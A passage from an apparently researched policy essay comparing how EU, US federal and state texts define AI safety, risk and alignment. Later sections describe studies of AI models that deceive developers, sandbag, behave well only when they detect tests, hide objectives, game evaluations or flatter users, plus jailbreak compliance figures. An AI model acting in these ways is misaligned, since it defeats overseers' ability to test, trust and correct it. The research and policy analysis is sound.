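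0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 10 deaths a year.

Nearly all of that figure comes from the estimate the assessor thinks is probably wrong. Article 3(2) contains no rule for choosing the weights. Teichmann interprets the Act's outright bans as applications of the precautionary principle, under which lawmakers may act to prevent a severe harm before the science is settled. But those bans apply to specified practices, such as social scoring, and none is aimed at mass-casualty accidents.

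### The twelve risks in NIST's generative AI profile

NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024), a voluntary companion to its Risk Management Framework, describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The risks can be sorted by whether the problem is mainly what the AI produces, what a person does with it, or how the model behaves.

| Main problem | Risks in the profile |
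|---|---|
| Content | Dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content; information integrity; intellectual property |
| Misuse | Information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; information security |
| Model behaviour | Confabulation (confident false statements); harmful bias and homogenization; data privacy; human-AI configuration |
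| None of these | Environmental impacts; value chain and component integration |

Some of these placements are debatable. Information integrity includes deliberate disinformation campaigns, which are misuse, and information security includes attacks on the AI as well as attacks that use it. NIST also doesn't present all twelve as safety risks, since "safe" is only one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its framework. Still, under this sorting, the profile mostly covers AI safety in the broad sense. Help with weapons of mass destruction is the risk closest to the catastrophic sense, followed by help with cyberattacks.

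The twelve risks listed in NIST's Generative AI Profile do not include loss of control. The nearest is human-AI configuration, which covers over-reliance, emotional attachment and similar problems in how people relate to an AI. A public draft from April 2024 came closer to covering loss of control, because its definition of human-AI configuration also mentioned misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems, but the final definition left both out.

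NIST's general reason for such omissions was that the profile covers risks for which there was already empirical evidence and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That rule is reasonable for a document that companies use to plan tests, but the resulting list of risks dates quickly. Less than a year later, *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on liability for advanced AI, cited research on model capabilities that might enable deception or the circumvention of safety measures.

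The parent framework does recommend being able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its expected behaviour. It treats human control as an available remedy for other failures, but in a loss-of-control scenario, human control itself has failed.

### Where the European standards stand

The European Commission's latest formal order for standards, the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for work on high-risk systems in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. The standards may not contradict the AI Act's definitions, which prevail where the wording differs. Article 3(2) of the Act therefore also fixes the meaning of "risk" in the standards.

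That requirement made existing international standards hard to reuse. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, much international work on AI protects the objectives of the organisation using the AI, while the Act protects individuals. A bank might count a biased lending model as a small risk to its own business, even if the model seriously harms rejected applicants. The Commission's *General FAQ* on standards gives a similar reason for not relying on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The standard's goals and definitions do not match the Act's.

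To catch up after their missed deadline, the two bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a new target of late 2026. By early December 2026 the position was as follows:

- **Quality management (EN 18286):** finished in July 2026. The Commission listed it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, so it now carries the presumption of conformity.
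- **Risk management (prEN 18228):** still a draft. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition, was open for public comment until 11 November.
- **Cybersecurity (prEN 18282):** also a draft, with publication planned for January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page.

CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several other standards may not arrive until April 2027 and that the Commission has been preparing guidelines as a fallback. The duties these standards support begin in December 2027, so providers may have only months to adapt.

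EN 18286, the first finished standard, covers quality management systems, which are the procedures a company uses to govern, document and maintain its products. Such a system makes careful work more likely, but a company can follow good procedures and still misjudge a hazard. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), therefore exaggerates in claiming that the standard "changes everything".

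CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) builds on product safety practice and extends it to fundamental rights. Unlike Guide 51, it covers damage to property or the environment only where that damage can affect people's health, safety or rights. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. In Guide 51, the tolerable level of risk reflects the values of society. Under the draft, the provider first judges what those values permit, and a regulator might examine that judgement only later.

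None of this work covers the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. The requested standards will apply to a high-risk system that contains such a model, for example a recruitment tool built on a commercial language model, but not to the model itself. A standard for the models is not close either. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to try out the voluntary Code of Practice first, and that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030.

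### Does the engineering meaning fit general-purpose models?

The main argument for the engineering meaning of safety is that outsiders can check whether a system meets it. A regulator can ask for the list of hazards, the test results and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and can point to a missing item. An inspector would have much less to check if safety meant "aligned with human values".

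Other industries have used this approach with dangerous technology for decades. Kierans and colleagues describe aviation software rules that require documentation at every stage of development, which lets authorities audit it. They argue that these rules helped innovation by making liability more predictable. They also cite research in which hazard analysis methods from aviation and medicine found real problems in machine learning, although the methods needed continuous monitoring after release to stay workable. Voluntary standards can also matter in court. In a 1932 American case, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats had none, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved.

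An industry can follow the engineering method on paper and still miss its largest risk. Japan had formal nuclear safety procedures before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, but researchers found that its system of governance encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge".

General-purpose models also fit poorly with the method's assumptions, including that a system's purpose is known. The Act defines intended purpose in terms of a specific context and conditions of use, and the Commission's request defines accuracy as the ability to perform the task for which a system was designed, but a general-purpose model has no single task. Kierans and colleagues add that the danger can come from a model's capabilities whatever its intended use, and can arise during training or internal use, before there is a product to assess.

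Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, argues that Article 3(2)'s definition of risk comes from legal and insurance traditions in which people can foresee harms and assign them probabilities, and that applying it to these models gives regulators false confidence. This overstates the problem with the definition, which doesn't require a precise number. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but nobody has comparable figures for the steps by which a model might come to deceive its developer. The criticism is therefore strongest for the rare and severe harms that matter most to researchers on catastrophic risk.

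Engineers who test a component assume that it behaves in the test as it will in use. Volkswagen broke that assumption when it sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. People wrote that deception into the software, where investigators could eventually find it. An AI model with hidden aims might behave well in tests without anyone having intended it to deceive, and its weights contain no readable code that would reveal the deception. The Commission's request offers little help because it ties the standards to methods that are already accepted good practice, and methods for detecting hidden aims are still largely experimental.

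These objections apply mainly to the model on its own. Once a company builds the model into a tool for reading X-rays, the purpose, the conditions and many of the harms are known again, and the engineering method is mostly effective again. For the model itself, frontier frameworks avoid part of the difficulty by setting thresholds for capability instead of risk. A developer can test whether a model gives expert help with a pathogen without estimating how many people will ask for it. But a capability threshold does not show how much risk remains, so nobody can compare the result with a level of risk that society has agreed to tolerate.

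## Safety in executive orders

American presidents have mostly used "safety" without defining it, and since January 2025 the White House has preferred "security". Their orders do define which models and uses they cover, and those definitions have changed a lot in three years.

### Order 14110 and its three dangers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defines 33 terms, including "crime forecasting" and "Open RAN" (a way of building phone networks), but not "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy". Its closest equivalent to a definition is a policy statement that testing should help ensure that AI systems work as intended, resist misuse and comply with federal law.

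That policy puts equity and civil rights under a separate heading, which suggests that a biased hiring tool counted as a civil rights problem, not a safety problem. But the order relied on red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, to show that models were safe, and its definition of red-teaming includes a search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Critics who thought that "safety" had come to include politics could cite that phrase.

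The order was much more precise about which models worried the government. A "dual-use foundation model" has at least tens of billions of weights, works in many contexts, and is very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to be. The order gives three examples of the danger:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
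- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The last of these comes close to what researchers call loss of control, although the wording is unclear about who does the evading. It could mean a model that deceives its developer, or a criminal who uses a model to hide from the police. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous abilities, so the test applied to the model rather than the finished system.

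Companies developing these models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights and what their red-team tests found. Until the department set its own technical conditions, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California later adopted the 10^26 figure. The order did not set a level of danger at which a company had to hold a model back.

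A year later, the White House's national security memorandum *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) did define AI safety as the ways people and organisations reduce potential harm from malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents and unintended behaviour of AI. This is the broad research sense, and it includes misuse, which some researchers treat as a security problem. But the memorandum directed federal agencies rather than companies, and Biden left office three months later.

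### What federal agencies may use and buy

In March 2024, the White House budget office issued a memo, M-24-10, on the government's own use of AI. It defined "safety-impacting AI" as AI whose output drives actions or decisions that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Well-being included mental health, so a counselling chatbot run by a federal agency would probably have qualified. A separate category, "rights-impacting AI", covered hiring tools. Agencies had to assess, test and monitor systems in either category or stop using them, unless they obtained a waiver or extension.

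President Trump revoked President Biden's Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through a general order, Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Order 14179, issued three days later, required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). It made American dominance in AI the goal, called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and defined only one term, "artificial intelligence".

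In April 2025 the budget office replaced its two categories with one, "high-impact AI", which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The new memo, M-25-21, changed less than the politics around it would suggest. It still requires testing before use, impact assessments and human oversight. It dropped the separate duty to look for and mitigate algorithmic discrimination, but impact assessments must still consider civil rights.

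Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" sets two principles for large language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into its outputs. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as such a dogma but gives no general test for recognising others.

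The administration's main example was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders. The images were inaccurate, and a government has good reason not to buy unreliable software. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites the order as one reason to fear that officials might secretly demand changes to a model's content before allowing its release. A model could pass both of the order's tests and still give excellent help with a cyberattack. Truth-seeking overlaps with research on honest AI, but the order applies it to a model's answers, and a model that answers accurately can still hide its aims.

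### What the order on state laws spares

The December 2025 order on state laws, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives several reasons for a single national policy: fifty sets of rules are hard for start-ups to follow, some state laws reach beyond state borders, and others push developers to embed ideological bias. As an example of such bias, it cites a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it says may force models to produce false results.

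The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law to override them. The draft must exempt state laws on child safety, most data centre infrastructure, and how states buy and use AI. A state rule to stop chatbots from encouraging children to self-harm would therefore survive, but the same rule for adults might not. Catastrophic risk is not among the exemptions, so California's and New York's frontier AI laws have no explicit protection. The exemptions apply only to the proposed federal law and do not stop the task force from suing over state laws in the exempt areas.

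California used its freedom over purchasing in March 2026, when *Executive Order N-5-26* gave officials 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that sell to the state. Vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, models that display "harmful bias", and violations of civil rights and liberties. The order also requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds a designation improper, state agencies will get guidance on how to keep buying from that company.

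California and the federal government both use their purchasing power to influence what models produce, but their requirements differ. A company selling the same recruitment assistant to both might have to show the federal government that it has not built in a diversity agenda, and show California that it limits harmful bias. These requirements don't necessarily conflict, since a tool that judges applicants accurately could meet both. California's order connects its certifications to "public safety", but it does not specifically address loss of control or mass-casualty weapons.

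### Early access and a secret threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), followed on 2 June. The order never uses the word "safety". It created a new category, the "covered frontier model", which depends on a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

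This makes the definition narrower and harder to use than Biden's. It no longer covers help with biological weapons or the evasion of human control. It would cover a model that hides its aims from its developer only if the model were also very good at hacking. A company can estimate its training computation in advance, but it can't know whether its model meets a secret threshold unless the government tells it. However, a direct test of hacking ability measures that danger better than computation does, and publishing every detail could help attackers or developers trying to game the test.

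Developers who join the order's "voluntary framework" give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developers and officials choose together. These partners get access before the public does, so the public could wait longer than 30 days, although some summaries describe the period as 30 days before public release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

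Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter requiring a licence before foreign nationals could use its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules let the department tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that they returned on 1 July.

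The letter's legal basis was doubtful. The regulation it cited applies to military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners. It is also unclear whether answering a prompt exports anything. Releasing technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export, but a chatbot user sees only the model's answers, not its weights. The department's best argument is probably that a rival could train its own model on huge numbers of these answers, a practice called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the export rules exempt compiled software from this kind of control, even though people can reconstruct source code from it.

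### Is this licensing in practice?

Many observers, not only the administration's usual opponents, thought the supposedly voluntary programme was compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that it was an involuntary system of preapproval. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request, instead of to the public as planned. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this to mean that the policy would extend beyond Anthropic. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

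The administration rejects this description. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the government does not give approval for private companies' releases. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a White House post saying that oversight of models "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The administration also had a serious reason to act, since a model that finds and exploits software flaws can threaten hospitals, banks and utilities. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same.

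The term "licensing" is literally accurate for Fable and Mythos, because the letter imposed a licence requirement. The GPT-5.6 case is less clear. OpenAI agreed to a request, but refusing would have been risky because a competitor had just lost its two best products. It is fair to call this licensing in practice for the most capable models, at least during June and July. Just Security argues that the government could not legally have created mandatory preclearance without a supporting statute, and that the order invokes none.

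The system also lacks features that licensing normally has, such as public criteria. The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records. The government released 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). By early November the administration had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

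Some critics want the government to have more power and to use it openly. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the benchmark as a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's order offered, but says the scheme should be mandatory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action arbitrary and suggests that it had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic than with fear of the model. It also notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

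### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States both founded AI safety institutes in 2023, and both removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and continued to study loss of control and fund alignment research. In Britain, "security" therefore still covers most of what "safety" means when it refers to catastrophic risks.

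The U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for dangerous capabilities. It would also assess foreign models, including by searching for hidden backdoors, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

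The list of dangers also became shorter. In his 2024 memorandum, Biden had asked the institute to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The institute's 2025 remit is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" allow tests of autonomy, but "demonstrable" discourages work on dangers that have not yet appeared.

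MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the institute continuing its "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

### Did the work change?

The institute's published tests offer some evidence for both views.

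| | As the AI Safety Institute | As CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Main published model tests | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in late 2024 | DeepSeek models in 2025 and 2026; Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in 2026 |
| Timing | Before release, with the UK institute | Mostly after release |
| What the tests examined | Biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development; for Claude, also safeguards | For DeepSeek in 2025: general ability, cost, cyber skills, resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks, and political content |

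Much of this work is the same as before. Testing for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, was considered safety testing before it was considered security testing. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models used for comparison. The institute has also written on its research blog about models that cheat on their evaluations, a problem close to the reward hacking that safety researchers have studied since 2016.

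In a new test of political content, CAISI measured how often the Chinese models repeated misleading narratives favoured by China's government. That may be useful to know before adopting a foreign model, but it has little to do with preventing physical harm. The institute's priorities had also changed. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI, three of which concern the adoption of American AI or competition with China.

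The published record probably exaggerates CAISI's shift to testing Chinese models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that voluntary testing before release continued under CAISI and that more developers joined. But in June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Outsiders therefore can't tell how thoroughly CAISI now tests American models, or whether it still looks for dangerous autonomy. It seems most likely that the change of name came with a real change of emphasis, while the central work on misuse continued.

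In September 2026, Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because he thought "artificial" described the technology badly. "It's superior intelligence," he said, as IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports. CAISI became CAISSI, its second renaming, but this time the assigned work did not change. The remit on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

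The government's new name for AI, "SI", may still cause confusion, because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities in nearly every field. According to NIST, CAISSI has released a draft guide to evaluating "SI-driven uplift" for comment. A researcher might expect the guide to be about superintelligence, but "SI" in its title means AI.

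## Alignment in research and in law

An AI is aligned to the extent that its goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Many researchers who work on catastrophic risk consider alignment the field's central problem, but legal texts rarely use the word. It appears in a recital and an annex of the EU AI Act and in the voluntary Code of Practice, none of which defines it. California's and New York's frontier AI laws describe some possible effects of misalignment without naming it.

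### Intentions, values and learned goals

The best-known narrow definition of alignment comes from the researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This concerns the AI's motives, so an aligned AI can still make mistakes. For example, an AI that buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. Learning about this preference would make it a better assistant but no more aligned. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment".

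Definitions of alignment differ in whose intentions they refer to. *AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026), a set of Stanford course slides, defines alignment by the goals that an AI's designers intend. Those goals can conflict with what a user wants, as when a user makes a request that the designers have trained the model to refuse.

A broader meaning of alignment concerns values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several things an AI could align with, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. An AI can follow an instruction literally and defeat the intention behind it, or carry out the intention and harm the person's interests. Gabriel favours aligning AI with moral principles. Because people disagree about morality, he thinks the task is to find principles that people with different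 beliefs could fairly accept, rather than discover the true ones.

Christiano deliberately leaves most of this out, because he wants a name for the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing, separate from working out what the right thing is. Some researchers object that this narrow definition makes urgent problems look secondary. A well-meaning AI could still damage people's values, for example by giving them moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

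Researchers also use "alignment" for the match between the goal a developer specifies in training and the goal the model learns. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for getting a coin, which always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it, because it had learned to run to the end of the level. Researchers call this a failure of *inner* alignment. It would be a failure of *outer* alignment if the developer had specified the wrong reward.

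Therefore, nobody can infer a model's goal from its training objective. Christiano compares this with evolution, which optimised humans for reproductive fitness without making them want to maximise it.

### Why an aligned model can be dangerous

A model that is aligned with its operator is dangerous if the operator wants to do harm, because it will help with a poisoning, for example. It can also do harm by mistake if it misunderstands an instruction or fails to foresee a side effect. One of Christiano's examples is an aligned AI that tries to build another aligned AI but builds an unaligned one.

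A misaligned model can also look harmless. The game-playing agent did well on every level with the coin at the end, so no test on those levels could have revealed what it had learned. Similarly, two language models might both answer politely and accurately, one because it has learned to help people and the other because it has learned that good behaviour earns approval from whoever is checking. They would behave differently only when nobody seemed to be checking. Some misaligned models really are harmless, because they are too weak to do much damage.

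A law that required only that AI systems do what their users want would permit a system to help a user poison someone. Some misaligned models would also satisfy a law that required only good test results.

### Where legal texts and standards come close

The European Commission publishes the Act's recitals online, including *Recital 110*, and the Code's safety chapter is available from the Future of Life Institute as *Safety & Security Chapter*. The American wording below comes from AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

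| Text | Closest wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, recital 110 (law) | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Describes a risk |
| AI Act, Annex XI (law) | "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning" | Duty to document |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 1.3 (voluntary) | "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values" | Lists sources of risk for signatories to consider |
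| Code of Practice, Appendix 1.4 (voluntary) | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Signatories commit to assess and manage this risk |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, catastrophic risk (state laws) | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Part of a definition on which duties depend |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, critical safety incident (state laws) | "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | Duty to report |
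| S. 2938 (federal bill) | "pursues goals that are different from those intended by human designers or operators" | None unless enacted |
| ISO/IEC 22989, "controllability" (voluntary standard) | "intervene in the system's functioning" | Defines a term |

Recital 110 can help courts interpret the Act, but it doesn't create a duty by itself. It refers to human intent without specifying whose, and it attributes the concern about alignment to "international approaches". Annex XI is binding, and it requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe their alignment work, where applicable, in their technical documentation. In the annex, "alignment" means a kind of training, so a provider can comply by describing the training, whether or not it worked.

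The Code of Practice comes closest to the research meaning. It classes misalignment as a "propensity" (something a model tends to do) rather than a capability (something it can do). The other propensities it lists include "lawlessness", harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, and collusion with other AI systems. Signatories must consider these propensities when identifying systemic risks, and must always assess the risk of loss of control.

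The Code is less demanding about the later steps of testing models and defining risk tiers. Signatories must test a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", which gives them some choice about what to test. They must define the risk tiers by capability, but they may choose whether to include propensities. A model could therefore show clear signs of misalignment without reaching any tier, although its developer would still have to consider those signs when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

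In California and New York, evading control counts towards catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to mass casualties or very large damage. Large developers' frontier frameworks must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. A clause on deception applies more directly. It requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York's amended law includes this clause.

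Neither state defines "deceptive techniques" or "evading", and neither mentions a model's goals. The wording about control might cover both a model that left its developer's control through a software fault and one that was pursuing its own aims. This makes the clause easier to enforce because nobody has to prove a motive. President Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110 also referred to evading human control without mentioning goals.

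The federal bill, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, does mention goals. It also defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding true capabilities and objectives. Developers would have to join a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced system, or pay at least $1 million a day. MIRI, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction, praises this focus in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. But the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is too broad, because it includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, such as a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200.

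The nearest term to alignment in technical standards is controllability, which in ISO/IEC 22989 means that a person or another outside agent can intervene in how a system works. The two differ, since a badly misaligned machine with a reliable off switch is controllable and a well-aligned space probe that has lost radio contact is not. NIST's recommendation on shutting down systems that misbehave is similar. The AI Act makes part of this idea a duty by requiring, from December 2027, that the people who oversee a stand-alone high-risk system be able to stop it safely. For a very capable model, however, controllability may depend on alignment, because a misaligned model could hide the reasons for switching it off.

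### Three test cases

Researchers would call a model misaligned if it behaves well only when it believes someone is testing it, whether they care about the developer's intentions or about human values. The Code covers this case fairly well. It lists a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated among the possible sources of risk, and it requires state-of-the-art techniques to minimise deception during tests. One such deception is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide an ability.

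The state laws are harder to apply, because the deception clause excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a model deliberately underperforms on an ordinary test of hacking skill, the exclusion probably doesn't apply, because the developer did not design the test to elicit deception. The developer may therefore have to report the incident. If the developer instead designs a test to see whether the model will secretly disable its monitoring, and it does, the exclusion applies. This is sensible, since a duty to report every such result would discourage developers from running these tests. But a model that recognises these tests will behave well in them, so the developer has to catch its deception in ordinary use.

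In California and New York, the reporting deadline also depends on what the developer knows, so a developer who never finds out about an incident has nothing to report. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours, which can start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

A model that perfectly obeys a malicious user is aligned with that user and misaligned with most people's values. Whether it is aligned with its developer depends on what the developer wanted. If the user wants a biological weapon, the state laws cover the risk whether or not the model is aligned, because they refer to expert-level help with weapons. The clause on evading control fits badly, because the model is doing what its user says. The Code also lists weapons and large-scale cyberattacks separately from loss of control. If the user is stalking one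 person, the harm is far too small to meet the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, and ordinary criminal law mainly applies.

A model that flatters users into bad decisions shows what researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it was too flattering. The company said it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback and had no test specifically for sycophancy before release. The model had learned to please people, which was close to what OpenAI had rewarded but not what the company wanted. The case also shows why Gabriel separates preferences from interests, since users may want praise at the time even if it leads them to bad decisions.

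The law covers this problem least. The model does not escape anyone's control, and bad personal decisions seldom amount to a catastrophe. The Code's category of harmful manipulation covers the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A popular chatbot reaches a large population, but a general habit of flattery probably does not target anyone. The AI Act also bans some "purposefully manipulative" techniques that cause significant harm, but a court would have to decide whether the ban covers an unintended habit. Signatories to the Code should at least consider the problem, because the Code includes public mental health among its examples of possible systemic risks.

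### How well researchers can measure alignment

Developers can measure many kinds of bad behaviour, and training can reduce them. In a 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions such as withholding important information from users. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the trained models also reasoned more often about whether they were being tested, and the researchers found that this reasoning made covert actions less likely, so some of the improvement may come from recognising tests.

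Models are fairly good at telling when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human baseline was 0.92. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, misbehaviour became somewhat more common.

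Test recognition can make a good result nearly worthless. Suppose that one model in ten has a harmful hidden goal, that such a model misbehaves in a test unless it recognises the test, and that all other models pass. If the models with hidden goals recognise the test 90% of the time, the chance that a model has a hidden goal after passing is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 9%.

The test has barely changed the original 10%. If those models recognise the test only 10% of the time, the chance falls to

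(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1%.

This is already a practical problem. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that Apollo had found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model had often mentioned being evaluated, so Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Access to a model's weights and training data helps auditors find hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and it is much harder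 to show that a model has no hidden goal.

### Should the law define alignment?

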